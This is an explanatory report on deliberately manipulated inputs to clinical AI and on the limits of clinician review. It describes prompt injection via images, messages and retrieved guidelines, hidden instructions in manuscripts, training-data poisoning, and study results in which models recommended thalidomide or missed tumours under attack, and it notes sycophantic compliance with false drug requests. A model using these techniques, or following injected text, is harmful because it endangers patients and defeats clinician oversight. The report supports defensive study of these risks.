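# Manipulated inputs to clinical AI and the limits of clinician oversight

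## What is clinician review of AI output, and what is a manipulated input?

Clinical AI is software that interprets medical information or drafts medical text for use in a patient's care. It classifies X-rays, summarises records, answers patients' questions and, in at least one US state, renews prescriptions. The usual safeguard is clinician review, in which a health professional checks an AI output before it affects care and often signs it off. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, calls the clinician the "final filter" and says the clinician's work is shifting from making decisions to reviewing them.

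AHRQ is referring to accidental faults, such as bias and hallucination (fluent text that the model has made up). A manipulated input is one that someone has deliberately altered or added to in order to change the AI system's output. It might be a referral letter, a scan, a laboratory report or a journal article. A check that works well against accidental faults may not work against tampering.

### The kinds of clinical AI

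An image classifier takes a scan or photograph and reports whether it shows a particular finding. A tool that flags possible lung cancer on a chest radiograph is one. Record summarisers and scribes produce documentation: an ambient scribe, for instance, records a consultation and drafts the clinician's note. The current ones run on language models, which are AI systems that read and write text. (A vision-language model also reads images or video.)

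Chat assistants talk to patients directly. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes one called g-AMIE, which the team built at Google. It interviews a patient by text, withholds any individual diagnosis or advice from the patient, and writes up the case for a physician, who decides what to tell the patient.

Other systems use retrieval, which means the software fetches documents such as guidelines or papers and adds them to what the model reads before it answers. When a clinician asks such a system about a drug dose, the answer is based on whichever guideline the software fetched.

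Agents take actions, such as renewing prescriptions. In Utah, an agent from the company Doctronic does this for about 190 common medicines. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the agent confirms the patient's identity, asks about medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It can then send the renewal to a pharmacy, or transfer the patient to a doctor if the request needs more attention.

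Many of these tools also fall under an older term, clinical decision support, which means software that gives clinicians alerts, summaries or recommendations about a patient's care, such as a warning that a patient may be developing sepsis. Dismissing an alert and proceeding is called an override. Alert fatigue is the tendency of clinicians who see many unhelpful alerts to respond to fewer of them. US law exempts some decision support software from medical device regulation. To qualify, a product must meet four criteria, one of which is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so clinician review matters legally as well as in practice. Connected medical devices that contain software can fall into a separate legal category, cyber devices, which must meet cybersecurity requirements.

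### Why a language model cannot keep instructions, claims and facts apart

A language model receives all its input as one stream of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That stream includes the developer's instructions, the clinician's question, and the letter or article the model has to work on. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, and nothing in that process marks one stretch of text as a command and another as material to work on. David C made this point for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

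Databases have a weakness that looks similar. In an SQL injection attack, someone enters database commands in a form field, such as the one for a surname, and the database runs them. Engineers solved this with parameterised queries, which stop the database from interpreting the field's contents as a command. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) describes an older parallel. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same channel as voices, so a caller could operate the switch by whistling. In the 1980s, a new standard moved the signals to a separate channel, so whistling no longer worked.

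Language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. Developers can mark which text is data, or train a model to prioritize its instructions over any text in a document that resembles an instruction. David C thinks these measures help lower the risk, but doubts that anyone will eliminate the vulnerability as engineers did for databases, and calls the models "inherently confusable".

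In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by placing text in what a language model reads so that the model follows it or is persuaded by it. The injection is direct when the text is in the user's own message and indirect when it is in a document, image or web page. Researchers can measure how well a model resists the first of these effects, following stray instructions. *ASIDE* (2025), which proposes building the separation of instructions and data into the model's architecture, uses a test with 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs. The tester inserts an unrelated instruction into either the instruction part or the data part and compares the outputs. A model scores well if it carries out the inserted instruction when it appears among the instructions and ignores it when it appears in the data.

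For medicine, though, even a perfect score on separating commands from data would not be enough, because the injected text can simply be a false claim, such as an allergy the patient does not have. A model that separated the two perfectly would correctly treat that claim as data and still repeat it. The model has only the text, and plain text carries no provenance, meaning a record of where content came from and who has changed it. Unless something else in the text contradicts the claim, the model has no basis for doubting it.

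Retrieval adds to the difficulty. Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) observe in *MPIB*, a benchmark for medical prompt injection, that retrieval-based systems implicitly treat the text they fetch as trustworthy. In one of their examples, the model treats a tampered guideline update as authoritative.

Prompt injection leaves the model unchanged, whereas data poisoning corrupts the data on which developers train a model, so the fault is in the model before it is used with any patient. Security researchers also use "poisoned" for documents in a retrieval library, but those documents are manipulated inputs because they do not alter the model.

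### How tampering differs from an ordinary mistake

An AI scribe may accidentally drop the word "not", or a summariser may invent a family history, and some of these errors are odd enough to stand out. Someone who manipulates an input chooses the error, and could choose one that looks right. Lee and colleagues note that injections in clinical language can produce polite, well-structured answers that still recommend a wrong dose or play down an emergency symptom. The attacker can also target one patient or one drug and leave every other output normal, which barely changes the system's overall accuracy figures.

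Manipulated inputs weaken two habits that help reviewers catch accidental errors. The first is knowing where the software tends to fail. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists known failure modes among the things radiologists weigh when they interpret an AI result, along with the image, earlier scans and the clinical context. But an attacker may cause an error of a kind the model doesn't usually make. The second habit is comparing the output with its source. This comparison can reveal a family history that the model invented, because it isn't in the record, but not a false statement in the record itself, because the summary matches it.

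Patients themselves may manipulate the input. When the Utah programme began, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported a concern that people with substance use disorders could try to manipulate automated systems to get drugs. It also reported a concern about ordinary error, that the AI might miss a subtle clinical cue or a drug interaction. The pilot excludes pain and ADHD medicines. An outside team that attacked the system to find its weaknesses reported potential vulnerabilities, according to the state's status page, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office responded that the guardrails substantially limit the likelihood of harm to "typical users", and that hard stops prevent unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances. Focusing on typical users makes sense for accidental error, but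 they are not the people who would try to fool the system, though they could be harmed by someone who did.

Researchers often test whether clinicians catch mistakes in AI output by adding one on purpose, called a seeded error. When they test models, they report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a manipulated input produces the output the attacker wanted. Each study defines success differently, so rates are hard to compare across studies. Lee and colleagues, for instance, count an attack as successful when a second model rates the harm in the answer at 2 or more on a scale from 0 to 4.

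### What the reviewer sees

Clinicians can approve every output, check a sample afterwards, or review only the cases the system refers to them. The Utah pilot combines all three. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires a physician to check each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. Physicians check every renewal for the next 1,000 patients afterwards, and then 5–10% of renewals each month. The company must show consistent safety in the first phase before the second begins, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026). Some accounts differ on the details. Becker's Hospital Review reports 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine rather than 250 patients, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription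 refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a 10% sample.

A physician who approves each output has the most to look at. g-AMIE's review screen shows the patient's main complaint, the full interview transcript, a structured note with the proposed diagnosis and plan, and draft messages to the patient. The physician can edit the note, then either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. A radiologist working with an image classifier sees the image along with flags, heat maps, boxes around suspicious regions and confidence scores, and can accept, reject or ignore the classifier's output.

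Even here, the reviewer depends on what the AI collected. Fierce Healthcare reported results from the first five months in Utah, when doctors were still checking every case. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew, and in 97% of cases at least one of two reviewers found the renewal appropriate, based on the information the AI had gathered. The physicians were judging whether a renewal followed from that information, so if some of it had been false, a renewal that followed from it would still have counted as agreement.

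With sampling, a clinician reviews a case only after it has already helped or harmed the patient. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works for a coaching chatbot that therapy clients have used in more than 350,000 conversations. A separate language model scores every conversation. Clinicians then read a subset: safety events first, low-scoring and unusually long conversations more often than others, and a random sample of the rest. Scult and colleagues prefer this to reading everything because, they argue, people are poor at watching for rare errors. The system is vulnerable to tampering because a language model does most of the sorting. A manipulated conversation that reads well could get a good score, and a clinician would then see it only if it were in the random sample.

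Clinicians see the least under escalation, because they review only the cases referred to them. In the same coaching tool, a second model checks each client message for signs of danger. If it finds a serious one, the software pauses the conversation, displays crisis resources and notifies the client's therapist, who decides whether to restore access. Doctronic's agent refers a case to a physician when the case is too complex, when pieces of information conflict, or when the patient's condition suggests a complication with the medicine. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. *Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), a medical commentary, reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September. It also quotes researchers in *JAMA Internal Medicine* who found no public sign that the system can see laboratory results or physicians'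 notes, and who warned: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Similarly, if manipulated input makes a case look routine, it triggers no escalation rule and no clinician is notified.

### One referral letter, three stages

In an invented case, a family doctor refers a 70-year-old woman to a cardiology clinic. She has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke, and the doctor asks whether she should start a blood thinner. Before the clinic opens the letter, someone adds a false statement that she once had a serious bleed while taking a blood thinner. The clinic uses a language model to summarise incoming letters and draft a plan.

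At the first stage, the clinic's software files the letter and passes its text to the model, with no note of who wrote which sentence. The attack would fail here if the clinic fetched a clean copy from the family doctor's own system, because that copy would not contain the added statement.

At the second stage, the model's output changes. The summary lists a major bleed in the patient's history, and the draft plan advises against the blood thinner. That plan is reasonable given the letter, so the change is hard to spot. The model might instead have left the statement out, or flagged that her medication list has never included a blood thinner.

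At the third stage, the clinician accepts the output. The cardiologist reads the summary, perhaps opens the letter, finds the bleed there as well, and signs. The patient goes home without a drug she needed. Asking her about the bleed or calling her doctor would have caught the error. Automation bias makes such checks less likely. It is the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite contradictory evidence, or to miss what the machine did not mention. In this case, the cardiologist at least saw the summary in time to act. If the clinic checked only a random 5–10% of summaries, there would be at least a 90% chance that nobody would review this one.

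The patient comes to harm only if all three stages of the attack succeed. The probability of that is the chance that the content reaches the model, times the chance that it then changes the output, times the chance that the clinician accepts the changed output. Measuring one factor gives little information about the other two. Lee and colleagues gave the model at least one tampered document in every test of indirect injection, and no clinician reviewed the answers, so their results measure only the second factor. Clinician review can lower only the third factor.

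## How can altered content reach the material that clinical AI reads?

Altered content can reach a clinical AI by several routes, some much easier than others. Anyone can type a false statement into an intake chat, but changing a scan in a hospital's archive requires access to the hospital's systems. The routes also differ in who sees the material first and how long an alteration lasts.

### What patients type

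Patients write directly to clinical AI when they answer an intake chatbot such as g-AMIE, or when they message a clinic through its online portal and software drafts the reply. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) used 51 such messages to compare drafts from Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health records, with drafts from two systems that the institution managed itself. Clinicians rated the institution's own systems higher but had occasional concerns about the clinical recommendations, and the study concluded that a person still needs to review each reply before it is sent.

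The reviewer sees the reply only after the model has read the message, and anyone with the patient's login could have sent that message. Patients have always left things out or made them up, and doctors can check by examining the patient or calling the pharmacy, but only if something prompts them to. A false message may affect only one reply, but if the software also writes the patient's account into the record, the false statement lasts as long as the record does.

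### Letters and records from elsewhere

Anyone with access to the sending practice's system, or to the mailbox a referral letter passes through, could change the letter. The receiving clinic usually can't check a particular sentence without asking the sender or the patient.

US healthcare organisations also exchange records over national networks, so an organisation on the network may be able to add to the history that other clinics see. Epic and several healthcare providers have sued several companies, including Health Gorilla, which connects organisations to one of these networks. HealthLeaders reports that the suit accuses defendants of inserting "junk data" into patient records so that they would appear to be treating the patients. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Epic, Providers File Lawsuit Against Companies Allegedly Profiting from Confidential Patient Records*, the plaintiffs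 say defendants did this to conceal what they were doing while they profited from the data. Health Gorilla "vehemently" denies the allegations against it.

The claims remain unproven, and Epic has dropped some of them. *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit* (Olsen, 2026) reported that Epic had accused SelfRx of retrieving more than 100,000 records. SelfRx said it did not know who took them. If the junk-data allegation is true, the people responsible had no interest in misleading anyone about a patient's care, but an AI summariser would still read the invented entries as part of the patient's history.

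### Notes copied from older notes

Clinicians often build today's note by copying parts of yesterday's. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, analysed 60,127 progress notes from one US intensive care unit. Between 2017 and 2022, the copied share of text in notes by residents (doctors in training) rose from 42% to 56%, while the share they typed or dictated themselves fell from 18% to 9%.

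The team also compared the copied text in 173 resident notes with medication records, radiology reports, orders and other primary data. Every note contained copied text, and 46% contained text from another author. In 86% of the notes, the copied text had at least one error, with an average of about three per note.

These were ordinary documentation errors, and most don't resemble a planted statement. About 61% were omissions, such as a plan that left out an antibiotic the patient was receiving. The other 201 are a closer comparison, because the note contradicted the evidence or was out of date. One note listed a drug as on hold while the patient was still getting it. Errors like this got into the notes even though the correct information was elsewhere in the same hospital's records. A false history of bleeding, supposedly from another hospital years ago, might have nothing in the record to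 contradict it.

A single reviewer judged all the errors, and the study did not measure how long each one persisted. Clinicians' accounts suggest that some persist for a while. In *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record*, respondents admitted that they sometimes forgot to update text they had copied, especially when they were busy.

Copied text matters more now that language models read large parts of a chart at once. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) gives examples of what clinicians request from such a tool, including an up-to-date problem list, a psychiatric history, and a one-line medical history that includes whether the patient is on blood thinners. A model answering that last request might find the same false statement in ten notes, all copied from one original, and treat it as well supported. Epic's software records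 whether each character in a note was typed, copied or filled in from a template, but a model that receives only the note's text doesn't get that information.

### Guidelines, papers and web pages

When a model retrieves documents to answer a question, people with no connection to the clinic or the patient can write what it reads. A hospital can limit this by restricting its software to guidelines its staff have chosen, but a chatbot that searches the web may read pages that nobody has checked.

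To test what happens to false medical claims online, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania. In early 2024 they described it in two blog posts and in two papers on a preprint server, a site that hosts studies before peer review. The papers contained obvious clues that they were fake, including a lead author whose name translates as "lying loser". By April 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and ChatGPT were describing the condition as real, sometimes to users who had asked only about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

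The preprint server has since taken the papers down, but *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India had already cited them as genuine in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal that later retracted the researchers' paper. It is not clear whether the chatbots learned about bixonimania in training or by searching the web. Their answers appeared within months of the posts, so at least some probably came from search.

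Publishing text doesn't guarantee that retrieval software will fetch it. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, planted text carrying malicious instructions in 11 document collections, including news, finance and scientific abstracts. The software never retrieved the planted text in response to ordinary questions, but did so nearly every time after they tuned the text to the software and to a particular question. The tuning cost as little as 21 US cents per question and did not require seeing the other documents in the collection.

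The bixonimania papers needed no such tuning to be retrieved, probably because they matched the topic people were asking about. A stray instruction has little to do with the user's question, but a false guideline about a drug's dose would match a question about that dose. False medical content may therefore be retrieved without tuning, which makes the finding that untuned instructions are not retrieved less reassuring for medicine.

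Thousands of web pages already contain planted instructions. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two other sources for phrases typical of such instructions, then checked the matches by hand. They confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. In the main dataset, site operators had placed about 81% of the injections, and ordinary users had added fewer than 2%, for example in comments. At least 87% of all the injections were invisible to a person viewing the page. Injections also tend to last. Of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier, 66% already contained one.

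Most of these injections were attempts to disrupt AI systems, detect them or stop them reusing a site's content. Khodayari and colleagues listed web scrapers, search tools, customer-support software and hiring software among the targets, but not clinical tools. In tests, models followed only a small minority of the instructions. The search relied on phrases typical of injected commands, so it would have missed a page like the bixonimania posts, which only made a false claim.

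Scientific papers can carry hidden instructions too. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) identified 18 preprints with concealed text aimed at AI peer reviewers. Ten included instructions to write a positive review, and three included instructions to recommend acceptance. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) notes that authors often hid the text by making it white or microscopic.

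Hidden text in a manuscript could also influence peer review at medical journals when reviewers use AI. *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, which tested hidden text in versions of a urology paper with deliberate flaws, notes that reviewers increasingly use commercial models even though the rules prohibit it. If hidden text gets a flawed paper published, a clinician's retrieval software may later fetch that paper as evidence. Removing the hidden text after publication would not fix the paper's conclusions.

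### Images and device readings

A hospital scan usually goes from the scanner to an archive, and an AI tool reads a copy. Hospital staff, equipment suppliers with remote access or an intruder on the network could alter the image on the way. The radiologist may be the first person to look at it closely, often with the AI's result already on the screen. Radiologists also compare new scans with old ones, so an altered scan can mislead later readers. Photos that patients take, such as pictures of a mole, are much easier to alter.

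Monitors and glucose sensors keep producing new readings, and a nurse who doubts one can repeat the measurement. The old readings stay in the record, though, and software that looks for trends may use them long afterwards.

Fact-checking doesn't help much with manipulated diagnostic evidence, which is why Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, separate it from false health claims. A doctor can check a claim about a vaccine against the research, but to trust a scan, the doctor has to know that it is authentic and belongs to this patient, which medical knowledge alone can't establish.

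### Training data

Data poisoning requires no access to a hospital. Developers train language models on huge collections of text, much of it from the web, so someone could publish misinformation and wait for a developer to collect it. The developer's filters are the main check, and the clinicians who use the model cannot inspect its training data.

In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues simulated an attack on The Pile, a widely used training dataset, by replacing some of its text with AI-written medical misinformation. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the main figures. Replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. That took 2,000 articles, which cost US$5 to generate.

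Standard open-source tests for medical language models did not detect the poisoned models, according to NYU Langone, the health system where some of the researchers work. The researchers also tried a separate program that checks a model's answers against a database of medical relationships, and it caught 91.9% of the harmful content in a simulation. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, which reports an experiment on breast cancer questions, also found that standard measures could hardly distinguish a poisoned model from a clean one.

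Alber and colleagues put the misinformation into the dataset themselves, so their experiment didn't test whether a real attacker could get it past whatever filtering the developer does. Their result is more informative about persistence. Once a model has learned a false claim from a web page, taking down the page doesn't remove the claim from the model. The developer has to notice the problem and then retrain or correct the model.

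AI agents that keep notes between sessions can have a similar problem without any change to the model. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) warns that a document an agent reads during a routine search could corrupt its stored memory and affect an unrelated task weeks later. None of the benchmarks in the survey tests for attacks that build up across sessions.

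### Who would have a reason to do it

Patients who want a drug or a benefit have the easiest route, because they only have to type a false answer. This was one of the concerns about Utah's prescription pilot. Such lying is plausible but so far not well documented, and it would be hard to document because a successful lie looks like an ordinary answer.

In 2019, Samuel Finlayson and colleagues argued in *Science* that medicine was especially likely to see attacks on AI. Large payments depended on what providers submitted to insurers, some providers already chose billing codes that exaggerated their care, and insurers were starting to use algorithms to process claims. Someone who stood to gain could therefore alter an image or a record so that the algorithm approved payment.

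The incentives are much the same now, but the technical barrier is lower. Altering an image to fool a classifier took specialist methods, whereas an ordinary sentence in a clinical note may be enough to fool a language model, and clinicians and their staff write such sentences every day. It is also harder to say where manipulation begins. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* describes research in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised the scores that AI reviewers gave them. If insurers' models respond to wording in the same way, a provider could gain without writing anything false. Concern about billing fraud by this route still rests mainly on incentives. The Epic lawsuit comes closest to an example, but it concerns the alleged concealment of data harvesting, not false insurance claims.

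Extortionists target health records. In December 2025, a hacker or group called Kazu announced a breach of Manage My Health, a New Zealand patient portal, and demanded US$60,000. Indian Weekender's *Patient data changed as major NZ health app MediMap hacked* reports that Kazu claimed to have 428,337 files, including test results and prescription details. Kazu threatened to publish the stolen data. An extortionist who can edit records could threaten to corrupt them instead, but this case is not evidence that anyone has made that threat.

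The evidence is firmest for commercial promotion as a motive. Khodayari and colleagues found 1,040 injections that promoted content or products. These were on ordinary websites, and there is no evidence that any of them changed medical advice, but a supplement seller could use the same techniques. The researchers who hid instructions for reviewers in their preprints had a professional motive, since they wanted their papers accepted.

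State actors might want to harm a particular official or undermine trust in a health system, and some have the skills to do it. This concern is based on what these actors could do, and the New Zealand breaches do not support it. The hacker in one breach wanted money, and the person who claimed responsibility for the other denied any political aim.

### Real incidents and the search for patient harm

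The February 2026 hack of MediMap is a confirmed case of someone altering patient records. Care homes, hospices and other providers in New Zealand use the app to record medication doses. The company took it offline after the breach. RNZ's *Patient data changed as major NZ health app MediMap hacked* (2026) reported that some of the altered records listed users as dead.

The company's initial investigation found changes to names, dates of birth, prescribers, places of care and resident status, according to Insurance Business' *Medication system breach hits aged care across New Zealand*. No one publicly confirmed changes to medication orders, but the outage disrupted medication rounds. A nurse searching for a missing resident found the person marked as deceased, then found more changes. Insurance Business' *Self-described MediMap hacker reports erasing seized health data* reported that the hacker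 had changed the patient's name in some records to "Charlie Kirk", the US activist shot dead in 2025.

These changes were easy to notice because staff could see that the resident was alive. A plausible change would have been much harder to spot. RNZ did not report that any AI system read the altered records, so the incident shows that outsiders can alter a clinical database, but not that they have misled a clinical AI.

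Real alterations have reached a patient database, web pages and scientific preprints. Bixonimania reached public chatbots as part of a test by researchers. False entries in shared records have been alleged but not confirmed. The evidence for altered images, device readings and training data comes from experiments.

None of these is a confirmed case of a patient coming to harm because a clinical AI read manipulated material. Baydili and colleagues also found very little evidence that AI-generated health misinformation, including medical deepfakes, had led to clinical harm. Their review covers more than manipulated inputs, and they caution that research missing from the literature they read may still exist.

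A case could also go unrecorded. ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, only expanded its reporting network to cover AI errors in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Staff would also have to recognise the tampering before they could report it. If they found a false statement in a patient's notes, they would probably assume that a colleague had made a mistake, and they would usually be right, given how many copying errors Grattan and colleagues found.

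## How often do manipulated inputs change what the AI says?

The evidence comes from experiments because there is no confirmed case of patient harm to study. Researchers add a false claim or a stray instruction to a model's input, then compare its answers with and without the addition. The attacks often work, with reported success rates ranging from 33% for one image model to 94% for a group of small chatbots. All of these tests start with the altered material already in the model's input.

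### Instructions added to images and messages

*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) describes an early medical test using images from 18 patients with confirmed tumours, three patients each for CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photography and microscope slides. The researchers asked vision-language models to describe each image, then repeated the request with added text meant to make the model ignore the tumour. They put this text in the request, in the image itself, or in another image shown to the model first.

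The team made 594 attacks on four models: Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Reka Core. Even without an attack, the models missed between 17% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 41% (Reka Core) of tumours, so the attack success rate is roughly the increase in the share missed. GPT-4o missed 22% of tumours without an attack and 89% with one, a success rate of 67%. The success rate was 51% for Reka Core, 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33% for Claude 3 Opus.

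Faint or tiny text worked about as well as large, clear text on GPT-4o and Reka Core. Faint text had much less effect on the Claude models, perhaps because they could not read it. Text in the earlier image did less damage overall. All 594 attacks reused the same 18 images, so the study covers many ways of hiding text but few patients. The models tested date from 2024.

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated 216 conversations between a patient and a chatbot. In half of them, software added an attack to the patient's third message. The team then checked what the chatbot recommended. The 12 scenarios included a person with a bad cough, for whom the attack promoted the opioid oxycodone, and a pregnant woman with nausea, for whom it promoted thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects. Some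 attacks tailored a suggestion to the patient's situation. The most dangerous ones included invented meta-analyses or guideline excerpts.

The attacks produced an unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 conversations (94.4%). Without an attack, the models made an unsafe recommendation in 4 of 108 conversations. In 75 of the attacked conversations, the unsafe recommendation persisted two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety.

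The models were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, all small, cheap and now dated. Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts, while the other two recommended it every time. In October 2025, the team tried the thalidomide scenario on larger models, using code in the browser to change the patient's first message before it reached the model. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in four of five. None of them recommended it without the attack, so the attack clearly had an effect. But five runs per model give only a rough idea of the rate, since a model that recommended the drug 60% of the time under attack would still do so in all five runs about 8% of the time.

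### False claims with no instruction

Many attacks contain no command. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, showed four models 100 short clips of operations and colonoscopies and asked, for example, whether bleeding or a needle was visible. In the text version of the attack, they added a false statement about the clip to the question. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most robust model, but its accuracy still fell from 0.80 to 0.45. Accuracy fell from 0.74 to 0.26 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 0.65 to 0.21 for OpenAI's o4-mini, and from 0.70 to 0.21 for Qwen 2.5-VL.

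The team also put a false caption in the corner of the video, styled like the output of detection software. When the caption stayed up for the whole clip, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was 0.50 and the other models scored between 0.16 and 0.24. A caption in the first frame alone lowered accuracy less, though o4-mini's still fell to 0.44. Captions could also cause false alarms. On clips with no bleeding, a caption reporting bleeding cut Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.03. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers occasionally included a warning that the caption did not match the video. The team ran these tests in February 2026, but on models from 2024 and 2025.

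Written cases give similar results. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) put fabricated details into clinical prompts. According to Respan, a software vendor, they gave six models 300 short cases, each with one invented laboratory test, physical sign or condition. Omar and colleagues found that the models elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. The average was 66%, and GPT-4o did best at 53%. Respan reports that the newer GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o in a 2026 follow-up, at 65%.

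Some of the same researchers then tested whether the type of document matters by putting false medical information into hospital discharge notes, simulated cases and social media posts. Realistic discharge notes fooled the models more often than social media posts did, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). The University of Nebraska Medical Center reports that the study used 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, but *Can Medical AI Lie?*, from Mount Sinai, which led the work, reports nine models and more than a million prompts.

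*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test on recent models. It uses 10,932 multiple-choice medical questions. For each question, a language model wrote a false sentence supporting each wrong answer, and the team added one of these sentences to the question. An attack counted as successful only if the model had first answered correctly and then got the altered question wrong, which largely rules out ignorance as an explanation.

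Zhou and colleagues tested seven models, some at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 11 configurations. The attacks lowered average accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0%, and 51.5% of them succeeded. In most of the successful attacks, the model switched to the wrong answer that the false sentence supported.

The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro at high reasoning effort, got 83.5% of the original questions right, but 65.0% of attacks on it succeeded. GPT-5.4 at medium effort scored 81.3%, and 36.1% of attacks on it succeeded. More reasoning made GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly more resistant to attacks, but it made both Gemini models less resistant. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the attack success rate rose from 37.5% to 54.0%.

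### Why a plain claim is enough

A clinical model is useful only if it accepts most of the information it is given. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, added both true and false statements to 8,627 of the MedMisBench questions. When a true statement supported the right answer, every model chose that answer more than 88% of the time. The models' tendency to use added information helped them here, but attackers exploit the same tendency.

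How often a false claim misleads a model depends on how the claim is presented. In MedMisBench, false claims succeeded 18.5% of the time when presented as a patient's own belief, 65.2% when stated as plain fact, and 69.5% when attributed to a guideline, discharge note or hospital procedure. Models therefore seem to give less weight to claims about a patient's condition when those claims are labeled as the patient's belief. If a scribe recorded a patient's false claim as medical history, it would appear as plain fact, and a model that later processed the record might be much more likely to accept it.

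Success rates also varied with the kind of claim. Invented exceptions, such as a contraindication that does not exist, succeeded 64.1% of the time, and false thresholds 60.9%. Irrelevant but eye-catching details succeeded only 20.9% of the time. Invented exceptions may work well because they don't contradict the model's general medical knowledge. A model that correctly recommends a drug for most patients can still advise against it for one patient because of a false contraindication. The false bleed in the cardiology referral letter is an invented exception.

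Linzmayer and Elhadad found that asserting without evidence that a wrong option was correct misled models more often than fabricating a clinical claim. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 49% of the time after the bare assertion and 21% after the fabricated claim, and two open models showed the same pattern. One possible reason is that a bare assertion, unlike a clinical claim, contains nothing the model can check against its existing knowledge.

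Fabricated evidence also seems to affect a model's reasoning earlier than a bare assertion does. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 reasoning traces in which a small model had reached the planted wrong answer without mentioning the planted sentence. They cut each trace at various points, attached the first part to a clean copy of the question, and let the model finish. With fabricated evidence, the model typically became as likely as not to give the wrong answer about a third of the way through the trace. With a bare assertion, this happened almost three-quarters of the way through. False evidence may therefore change how the model reasons about the case, while an assertion may mostly affect its conclusion. The comparison is tentative because models may commit to any answer late, and the researchers had no clean traces for comparison.

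The final answer often shows no sign of the influence. GPT-5.4 omitted the bare assertion from 87% of its answers and the fabricated evidence from 52%. When it did not mention the assertion, it still chose the planted option 61% of the time.

*When Helpfulness Backfires* found that models often complied with requests for false drug information even when they had the knowledge to recognise the requests as flawed. This tendency to agree with the user, called sycophancy, gives an attacker another advantage when the false text is in the user's own message.

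Zhang and colleagues argue that current models tend to give too much weight to text when it conflicts with an image or video. They asked the models to assess the colour, flow, source and quantity of any blood before deciding whether there was bleeding. A false caption made both the final decisions and these intermediate assessments less accurate, especially the assessments of flow and quantity.

### What counts as a successful attack

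The medical benchmark MPIB shows why these success rates can't be ranked against one another. Only 1,226 of its 9,697 cases are attacks, and the rest are ordinary or ambiguous questions. The published results cover 13 open-weight models, and the number of answers judged works out at 131 attacks per model in each test set-up.

Lee and colleagues, who built MPIB, report two rates from the same 0-to-4 harm ratings. The attack success rate counts answers rated 2 or more, and the clinical harm event rate counts only those rated 3 or more. When the attack was in a retrieved document, the model Qwen-2.5-32B had an attack success rate of 59.4% (38 of 64 cases) and a clinical harm event rate of 1.6% (one case). Someone could use the same answers to argue either that most attacks succeed or that almost none do serious harm.

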